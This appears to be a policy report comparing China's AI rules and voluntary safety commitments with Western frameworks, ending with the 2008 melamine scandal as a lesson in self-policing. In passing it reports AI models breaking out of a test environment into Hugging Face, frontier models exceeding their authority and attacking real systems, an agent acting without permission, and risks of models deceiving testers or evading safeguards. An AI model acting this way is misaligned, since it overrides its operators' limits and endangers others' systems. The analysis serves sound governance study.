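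2. The company tests the model and its training data. TC260's basic security requirements, which date from 2024 and became a national standard in 2025, set the pass marks. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5 percent of a set of questions it ought to answer. Staff also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand.
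3. The company submits its assessment to the provincial cyberspace office, along with documents such as its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials review the papers and try the model themselves.
4. The provincial office forwards the application to the national regulator, which decides and publishes the names of the services that pass.
5. The company displays the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page.

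The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the number of filed services at 748 at the end of 2025, so the total grew by two-thirds in ten months. The pace of new filings also rose, from 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October.

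Local officials help companies file their models. Beijing's cyberspace office offers one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by February 2026, more than anywhere else in China. Faster filing could mean that companies have learned what officials want, that the offices have become more efficient or that officials check less, and these figures don't show which.

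Filing works much like a licence, because a company can't lawfully open a covered service to the public without it. Officials can repeat the test by typing questions into the chatbot, so a company that writes a false report about its chatbot's political answers runs a serious risk that the provincial office will find out within minutes.

The test covers 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services. The first group includes subversion, threats to national security, terrorism and pornography. In its 2024 text, TC260 also told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these additional risks.

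The interim measures also don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train a very dangerous model and use it internally for months without filing anything. Some of the risks that most worry frontier AI specialists arise before any public launch.

### Labels, liability and crackdowns

Several other binding rules apply to the same companies. The recommendation and deep-synthesis rules have their own algorithm filings and security assessments, as the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains, so one product may have to go through more than one procedure. Since September 2025, providers of AI-generated content have had to add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Rules for services that imitate a human companion followed in April 2026. They require providers to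 set security requirements for each stage from deployment to termination, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It supports AI research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it leaves the details to other rules. The 2026 trial measures on AI ethics review apply more directly to laboratory work, because a review can take place while a project is still under way. China's general rules on science ethics, from 2023, already require an outside expert review for some kinds of AI research, including highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. However, a company's own ethics committee does the first review, so the quality of that review depends largely on how independent the committee's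 members are.

Courts may become another source of pressure. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) explains that, under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software-based generative AI service is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that greater autonomy raises the duty of care that developers and providers bear relative to users. If a company had publicly promised to red-team every model and then skipped the test, a claimant could cite the promise as evidence of what a careful developer does. Whether courts would accept this argument is a guess, but if they did, breaking a voluntary promise would carry legal risk.

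The cyberspace regulator also relies on campaign enforcement, short drives of inspections and penalties. The first phase of its 2026 campaign against misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. In February, officials had acted against false information that circulated without AI labels, according to that month's issue. Only 2,200 services in total were filed or registered even at the end of October. If the regulator counts products the same way in both cases, more than four-fifths of the products in the campaign weren't on either list. Much of the campaign probably hit small operators rather than the large developers that signed the AIIA's commitments.

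Large companies have their own reasons to fear regulators. In 2018 the cyberspace regulator ordered app stores to stop offering ByteDance's Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned the company's joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, who had said that his platform needed no editor-in-chief, apologised publicly and promised to align its algorithms with national values. According to Sheehan, the company barely survived this first regulatory crackdown.

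These rules support some of the AIIA's promises more than others. A signatory that leaves users' data unprotected probably breaks the law as well as its promise, and one that launches a chatbot without testing its answers will have trouble filing it with regulators. No comparable penalty exists for breaking the promises on frontier research or on setting and respecting a risk baseline.

### What the state can give

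Chinese governments at every level have things that AI companies want, and procurement is the one most directly linked to self-regulation. An AIIA or CAICT certificate doesn't give a company full legal protection, but Sheehan found that it helps sell AI products to government buyers. Companies therefore have a reason to get certified, even if the certificate is easy to earn.

The state also offers companies money and computing power. In January 2025 Singer noted a new government AI investment fund of $8.2 billion. Cities subsidise companies directly. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. Its eligibility section lists types of spending and industries, from self-driving cars to finance, but doesn't mention safety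 commitments.

Access to officials may be worth more than either. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes how local governments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 offered companies office space, faster logistics and some computing power, but people often described access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable help. At the national level, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. DeepSeek had recently signed the AIIA's commitments, but a much better explanation for the invitation is that it had also recently released one of the best open models in the world.

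Companies also gain access through standards work. Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft TC260's 2026 guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), an international body based in Beijing. The guidelines call for people to keep the power to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages. TC260 describes the document as a reference, so companies don't have to follow it. But a company that helps draft guidelines can argue for wording it can accept, and would find it awkward to ignore the result openly.

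None of these accounts describes a company that lost a contract, a subsidy or a meeting because it broke a safety promise. Local leaders' incentives may partly explain this. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A mayor does better on the first three when a local developer releases a strong model quickly. Safety counts mainly toward social stability, where a scandal over harmful content is a more immediate problem than weak testing of a model's cyberattack skills.

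State favour also has limited influence over AI companies. Central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, but companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Those customers matter more every year, since few people in China pay for text-based AI and a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from other countries. DeepSeek, by contrast, is now partly state-owned, and Graylin thinks its valuation depends on the expectation that the state will support it. The government could probably get DeepSeek to run almost any safety test, but only by requesting it.

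### What regulators mean by safety

The word 安全 can mean either safety or security, and Chinese officials have mostly used it to mean security. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators defined safety in practice as security and control of information. He found that the use of AI in making weapons got comparatively little attention, and that laboratories gave almost none to losing control of an AI system. Developers followed the government's rules, which they already found burdensome, and generally treated safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority.

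This evidence comes from conversations around one conference with mostly unnamed people, some of whom were advocating a position. Several told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. That argument suits companies that want more chips, but it is probably true to some extent, since testing uses scarce chips that are needed for other work. The description of regulators in these conversations, however, fits the filing rules well. The rules set precise pass marks for what a chatbot says, but none for whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

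Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He agrees that 安全 has usually meant public safety and social stability, but thinks this has begun to change. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory now test models and agents throughout development, and a group in Beijing studies catastrophic and existential risks. Both accounts can be correct, because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was looking at research institutes. But until the institutes have some power over companies, the regulators' priorities will matter more to companies deciding whether to keep a promise.

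### Since Xi's speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference with a speech saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Triolo called the speech groundbreaking. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American institute MIRI, quotes the speech as evidence that China is willing to cooperate, and cites the official text as its source.

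The idea wasn't new in Chinese policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), TC260's first governance framework dealt with loss of control in 2024, and the 2025 version went further. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers who had been preparing for some of the same risks that American researchers warn about. The July speech was different because the top leader raised the idea. Officials and companies in China pay close attention to what the top leader mentions, so the speech may have done more to raise the subject's standing than another technical document could.

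Several documents and announcements followed, prompted partly by a much-publicised accident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might outrun human foresight and control. The framework has a separate appendix on managing the risks of agents. According to a commentary by Zheng Youde in 第一财经, the risks it covers include models that obtain resources without permission, get around safeguards, deceive their testers or break out of isolation.

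That is much closer than content control to what frontier AI specialists mean by safety. But the framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. A firmer rule may be coming. In August a People's Daily commentary, which Xinhua republished, mentioned a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents. The verb it used (下达) usually means that the authorities have approved drafting a standard, so companies probably don't have to meet it yet. The legislation that Wang announced in November is also still to come. Neither the framework nor these plans yet require a developer to test a model for loss of control before releasing it.

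CAICT, which drafted the AIIA's commitments, seems to think the present pressures are too weak. Hu Naying, a safety official at its AI institute, wrote in Xinhua in October that CAICT's own tests had found that some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu wants highly autonomous models to be tested independently before release, and again whenever a model gets a major update, new tools or wider permissions. Hu also wants a cycle of testing, correction and retesting so that companies act on the industry's safety commitments. Hu concedes that China's methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities still need work.

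Independent testing also requires an organization with the right to demand it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the most technically capable candidate, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally require Alibaba, DeepSeek or other developers to hand over a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also builds frontier models, so a developer might reasonably object to being examined by a competitor.

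## Have AI companies in China and elsewhere kept their promises?

Most signatories of the AIIA's commitments have kept their promise to describe their safety practices publicly. There is much less evidence about whether they follow those practices, and three leading Chinese developers have published almost nothing on whether their main models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Western companies publish far more about those dangers, but by 2026 several of the largest had weakened what could have been their most demanding promise, to stop if a model became too dangerous.

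### What companies told the alliance

In July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed, eighteen companies disclosed their safety practices, and the AIIA set up a website for the disclosures, which cover all six promises. CAICT counted 43 items in its January 2026 report, including the structure of safety teams, risk-management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

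It is unclear whether the 43 items are headings that every company had to fill in or individual practices. In the first case, the website could hold up to 774 entries, and readers could compare companies line by line. In the second, the eighteen companies disclosed fewer than three practices each on average. CAICT calls the items 典型实践 ("typical practices"), which fits the second reading slightly better because 典型 can also mean "exemplary". CAICT doesn't say who chose them, but it drafted the promises, so it probably had a large part in the choice.

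CAICT also writes that future testing, using sandboxes and cooperation with third parties, could ensure that companies' disclosures are true and that their measures work. This proposal implies that probably no one had checked the disclosures systematically. CAICT may have asked companies for supporting documents, but its report doesn't describe doing so. In October 2026, Hu Naying called for such testing, which suggests that verification still wasn't routine.

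CAICT isn't an independent judge of the results. In its report, it thanks four signatories (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile) for their guidance and support.

The report's examples of good practice give some idea of where Chinese companies have put their effort. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risk. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it, and Tencent has built a tool that looks for known flaws in 30 AI software components. These are sensible measures against ordinary security failures. CAICT's only examples of testing whether a model hides its abilities or deceives its developers come from foreign organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research.

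Participation was high: 18 of the 22 companies that had signed by January 2026 took part. The other four may have joined too late to do so. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, five companies that hadn't signed in 2024 signed the expanded text of July 2025, which would explain the rise from 17 to 22 signatories. That is some evidence that companies signed the expanded text itself, although CAICT counts all 22 under the original commitments.

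### The overdue safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. By December 2025 none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies*, which draws on a review by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. Five of the other seventeen had not published one either.

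The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't published frameworks either, but they hadn't promised to. Mistral, the leading French developer, had promised one in Seoul and hadn't delivered it.

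Zhipu's missed deadline under the Seoul commitments is the clearest broken promise in the Chinese record, because anyone could check whether the company had met the date. Nothing suggests that the Chinese government objected. Zhipu had little to lose, since the commitments had no penalties and nobody in Beijing was asking for the document.

Legal requirements explain part of the difference between Chinese and American companies. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will do so from January 2027. An American company that publishes one now may just be obeying the law. But Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, before the California law took effect, so many companies kept this promise voluntarily, or at least early.

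DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't released the results. If so, it has done more about these risks than its publications suggest. But outsiders don't know how hard its testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, or whether a bad result would have delayed a release. Such secrecy is common in China. A survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

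### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it came from public documents, and the rest came from a survey that Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each domain and then across the six domains.

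The table shows the grades of the three Chinese companies beside those of Anthropic, which had the highest overall score, and Mistral, which had the lowest.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F |
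| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D- |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.66 | 0.33 |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and "existential safety" covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba, so poor scores aren't unique to China. Z.ai and DeepSeek scored higher in the previous edition, in winter 2025, when each received a D.

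The Chinese companies did best on current harms, the domain that depends most on how products behave. It includes benchmark tests, privacy, watermarks and the handling of serious incidents. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and praised it for openly reporting its models' misaligned tendencies. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission. DeepSeek did much worse on the benchmarks.

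On safety frameworks, the panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. It also gave some credit to companies without a framework for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". The panel was harsher about long-term strategy, calling it "complete passivity" to leave the whole question of advanced AI to government guidance.

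#### Is the index fair to Chinese companies?

The institute largely concedes the objection that the index rewards publication rather than safety. It says it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. An F in risk assessment therefore means that reviewers saw no serious tests, though DeepSeek may have run some. The index is better evidence of whether companies kept their promises to disclose, since a company that has told the public nothing about its frontier-risk tests has not shared its findings.

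Two of the 37 indicators also seem to measure agreement with the institute more than safety. One gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

A related objection is that Chinese companies answer to regulators, so they have less need to explain themselves to the public. To allow for this, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules in each domain. According to the summary, no binding national rule or national standard explicitly addressed frontier risks or specified how to assess them. This weakens the objection for frontier AI, because Chinese companies weren't passing a mandatory test out of public view. A draft standard from Shanghai lists weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but the evaluation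 it specifies for such dangers covers only cyberattacks.

The index could also be unfair to companies that publish their models' weights, as the leading Chinese developers often do. One indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). A company can't prevent this once the weights are public. The lower mark reflects a real risk, but openness also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can test an open model without asking permission. The index counts that benefit only indirectly, through an indicator on support for outside research.

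This objection explains little of the gap. The fine-tuning indicator is in the current harms domain, where the Chinese companies got their best grades. A company that publishes a model's weights can also publish a safety framework or its test results.

### What new models' documents leave out

In grading the companies, the institute compared what each had published about the dangerous capabilities of its main model. It found nothing published by DeepSeek about V4, or by Alibaba about Qwen 3.5 Max, on whether these models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out a cyberattack.

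Z.ai published slightly more about GLM-5. It indicated that the released version was the one that had gone through the final round of safety evaluations, but it gave no details of the evaluations for biological and chemical weapons. It also reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI system can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same test to assess cyber risk, but Z.ai reported its score outside any risk assessment, as developers do to show what a model can do. Z.ai could use the test as a safety measure by announcing in advance what score would lead it to add safeguards.

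In Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.7, nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get the model's help with known weapons. They found it good at combining published research but weak on new approaches. Anthropic concluded that the model needed strong safeguards. Meta found that its Muse Spark model, without safeguards, reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It then added protections, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model.

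Meta named a threshold, admitted that the model had reached it and explained why it went ahead. Readers who suspect that Meta was always going to reach that conclusion therefore have specific claims to dispute. The documents for V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max contain nothing comparable.

Some Western tests also come closer to verification. OpenAI reported that government institutes in the United States and Britain, which it doesn't control, ran cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5. But the index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers paid some of the outsiders who tested their models. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their tests only after its own staff had used the model widely for some time, which was too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

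### Tests by Chinese institutes

State institutes in China have begun to test for dangers that companies leave out of their model documents. In November 2025 CAICT published an evaluation of fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies*. One concern was how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is much closer to a test of dangerous capability than the filing process's questions about content. CAICT's general safety benchmark is broader, with more than a million test items and over 20 methods of attack, but its main categories are legal red lines, data security and social ethics.

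The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, went further in July 2025, when it and Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that they hoped other developers would adopt. The framework covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and sets two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches one, the developer should add protections and get further oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a model that crosses it may face restrictions on further development or release.

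For biology, one red line is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. To find out how close a model has come, the framework prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures skill in biology research. It asks developers to assess risk three times over:

1. Before development, they predict the model's capabilities from its planned scale.
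2. Before release, they test the finished model.
3. After release, they monitor how it behaves in use.

The laboratory has also built a set of frontier-risk evaluations and published a technical report on using it. Its methods resemble those of American and British testers. *Frontier Safety Policies* proposes that regulators require developers to run these tests on every new frontier model and report the results.

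The laboratory's framework shows that neither insufficient expertise nor an official ban on discussing the subject explains the lack of published safety frameworks in China. A Chinese company could adopt the laboratory's text, change a few thresholds and publish it within weeks. Eleven months after the laboratory's framework came out, Zhipu had still not produced the one it had promised.

The laboratory is a weaker check on other companies, because it competes with them and has no known power to demand their models before release. It can test an open model on the day it is released, but a red line is of little use by then because the developer can't take the weights back.

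### The White House commitments of 2023

American companies made comparable promises in 2023. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* included security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they searched for documents the company itself had released by the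 end of 2024. A company got one point if the documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and otherwise none.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, or about eight of the 48 available points, and eleven companies scored zero.

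A company that scored zero may still have protected its model weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a security team has good reason not to describe its defences. The same promises also applied to companies in very different businesses, some of which hardly develop models. But some points were easy to earn. One indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a company can score well on it with a well-written web page. The average of 53 percent therefore measures visible compliance, and real compliance could be higher or lower.

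The scores also don't show what difference the commitments made. Large AI developers might have red-teamed their models and paid outsiders to report flaws without any promise to the White House. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they changed as a result.

The AIIA did almost exactly that when it collected disclosures seven months after the first companies signed. The White House created no mechanism for monitoring its commitments or reporting progress to the public, so researchers had to search hundreds of documents. The Chinese scheme was better designed in this respect. But Wang and colleagues also want the disclosures to be verifiable, and neither government's scheme did well on that point.

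### The weakened promises to pause

The best evidence that a voluntary framework can change a company's conduct comes from Anthropic. In May 2025, the company couldn't clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the framework's danger thresholds, so it launched the model with stronger security for the weights and stronger defences against attempts to bypass its safeguards. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company named the threshold, and the framework had already specified the response.

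Those precautions didn't stop the launch. The promise to stop proved less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and cited collective action problems. Its new policy says only that it will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. According to the Future of Life Institute, three other leading companies had also retreated by the summer:

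- OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently, and its leaders can override the company's safety advisory group.
- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta weakened its own commitments to pause.

Anthropic's reasoning has some force. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful developer may still produce the dangerous model a few months later. The careful company will also have lost money and influence over how the industry develops. But every company can make the same argument, and if each will stop only when the others do, none has a reason to stop first. The index's reviewers warned of a collective race to the bottom. The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks exceed the threshold makes no exception for what competitors are doing.

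By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Their support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. The proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such an agreement would need a shared way to tell when a Chinese model had become too dangerous, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no thresholds of their own.

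The retreat counts heavily against voluntary commitments, because the companies abandoned the most expensive promise as their models were becoming more capable. Their frameworks still had some value because they were public, which let outsiders compare the old texts with the new ones and notice the changes.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, along with OpenAI's president, signed a new set of promises at the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump also signed it. Recent accidents, including the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, had made AI safety a public issue. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes the document's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own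 technology safely".

China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside body assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board makes sure that the company corrects every problem found.

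Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding and names no penalties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a decision to stick to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

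The accord resembles a Chinese pact in some respects. The companies made promises in their own names at a ceremony hosted by the head of state, and a government task force has since followed up on them. The government can also pressure the signatories in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model under an export-control directive, within days of the model's release. A company that saw this might take a "morally binding" promise more seriously than the text alone would justify.

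The American document requires an outside assessment of each company's controls, an important safeguard that the AIIA's 2024 and 2025 commitments lack. But as reported, none of its four layers obliges a company to set a danger threshold in advance or to hold back a model that exceeds it, so in that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the task force agreed on several in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to convene its independent board committee. The first deadline is still weeks away, so no company has missed one yet.

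The deadlines will make some failures easy to spot. By January anyone should be able to ask whether Meta or Nvidia has hired an auditor, and which one. But a company can hire an auditor without changing how it builds models. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also choose their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

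Another part of the American system is harder for outsiders to assess. A June 2026 executive order led to a separate voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models, and the government kept the framework's text private. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Government reviewers may learn more from that access than any public disclosure would reveal, but as long as the rules stay secret, nobody else can tell whether a company has followed them.

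## Why did self-policing fail in Chinese food, and what improved it?

In 2008, infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics, made about 300,000 Chinese children ill. The state had exempted Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, from routine inspection and left it to check its own products. Sanlu found the melamine about three months before the public heard of it. Infant formula has probably become much safer since then, because the government closed weak producers, set limits on melamine and took control of recipes. Progress has been slower where food companies rely on one another's paperwork. In 2024, reporters found tanker trucks carrying cooking oil just after a coal-based chemical, without being cleaned in between.

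### What Sanlu knew and when

In 2000, China began exempting some companies from food inspection to help makers of high-quality, internationally competitive products, according to Dairy Foods' *Chinese milk scandal broadens* (2008). Sanlu, a large dairy company in the northern city of Shijiazhuang, had an exemption. The policy relied on the idea that a company with a good reputation would take care to protect it. As a result, inspectors gave the least attention to some of the companies whose mistakes would affect the most people.

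Sanlu bought raw milk through collecting stations, which pooled the output of many farms. Someone at a station could add water to have more milk to sell, then add melamine to hide the dilution. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), a study by World Health Organization staff, reports that by 1 December 2008, after screening 22.4 million children, the Chinese health ministry had counted 294,000 cases. Of the children who fell ill, 51,900 had gone to hospital and six had died.

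The true number of cases was probably higher, because many children with kidney or bladder stones had no symptoms and some stones were too small for standard methods to detect. Infants who drank the worst-affected brand took in roughly 40 to 120 times the daily amount of melamine that World Health Organization experts considered tolerable.

Sanlu and the officials around it had months of warning:

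- **December 2007:** Parents were already complaining to the company about sick babies.
- **1 May 2008:** The first child died.
- **June:** Sanlu detected melamine in its products.
- **2 August:** Fonterra, Sanlu's partner in New Zealand, learned of the contamination.
- **Early August:** Sanlu told the Shijiazhuang city government.
- **22 August:** Fonterra told New Zealand's embassy.
- **9 September:** The provincial government finally heard, and the newspaper Shanghai Daily reported that 14 babies in Gansu province had kidney stones.

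The Fonterra dates come from a New Zealand ministry's timeline, which the company accepted, according to the NZ Herald. The Herald also reported that a Chinese cabinet investigation found the Shijiazhuang officials had broken the rules on reporting major food safety incidents. Beijing hosted the Olympics that August, and ChinaFile connects the suppression of the scandal to the Games.

Sanlu's own testing found the melamine, but the managers who received the result also decided who else would hear about it. They had a brand to protect, and the city officials had a major local company to protect. Stricter internal testing would have found the melamine sooner, but it wouldn't have made anyone pass the result on.

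Sanlu was also far from alone, as investigators found contaminated formula from 22 manufacturers. The state inspectorate reported 22 contaminated formula products, and 17 of them contained more than 10 milligrams of melamine per kilogram, ten times the limit many countries adopted for infant food. An industry body that wanted to punish offenders would have had to punish many of its own members.

The government abolished the inspection exemptions within days of the scandal. The head of the national quality inspectorate, Li Changjiang, resigned.

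### How melamine fooled the protein test

Dairies check the protein content of raw milk partly because adding water lowers it. The usual test estimates protein by measuring the total nitrogen in a sample and multiplying by 6.38, because nitrogen makes up a nearly constant share of milk protein, about 15.7 percent by weight. The method works well as long as almost all the nitrogen comes from protein.

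Melamine breaks that assumption. Each molecule contains three carbon, six hydrogen and six nitrogen atoms, and nitrogen makes up about two-thirds of its weight. One gram of melamine in a kilogram of milk therefore adds about 0.67 grams of nitrogen, which the laboratory reads as protein:

0.67 × 6.38 ≈ 4.3 grams of apparent protein per kilogram, or about 0.4 percentage points.

Suppose a station has milk with 3.0 percent protein, just above the old legal minimum of 2.95 percent. It mixes nine parts of milk with one part of water, which gives it 11 percent more to sell but lowers the protein to 2.7 percent. A dairy should reject this milk, but adding about 0.6 grams of melamine per kilogram brings the protein reading back to 2.95 percent, so the milk passes.

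Sanlu's formula contained enough melamine to affect protein tests. Researchers collected 40 Sanlu powders from children's homes and found melamine in 93 percent of them, with a median of 1.9 grams per kilogram. That amount would have raised the powder's measured protein by about 0.8 percentage points.

This was a clear case of paper compliance, because the milk met the required protein level in tests while its actual protein content fell. Raising the minimum would not have solved the problem, since cheats could have added more melamine, and testing for nitrogen more often would have produced more false passes.

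The trick had already come to light in 2007, when melamine deliberately added to a pet food ingredient caused kidney failure in American pets. Companies and regulators therefore had a public warning, more than a year before the Chinese scandal broke, that a nitrogen test could miss adulteration. After 2008, China and several other governments set limits on melamine itself, which laboratories can measure directly. This blocked this method, but a cheat could still look for another cheap substance containing nitrogen that nobody tests for.

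### The dairy associations after the scandal

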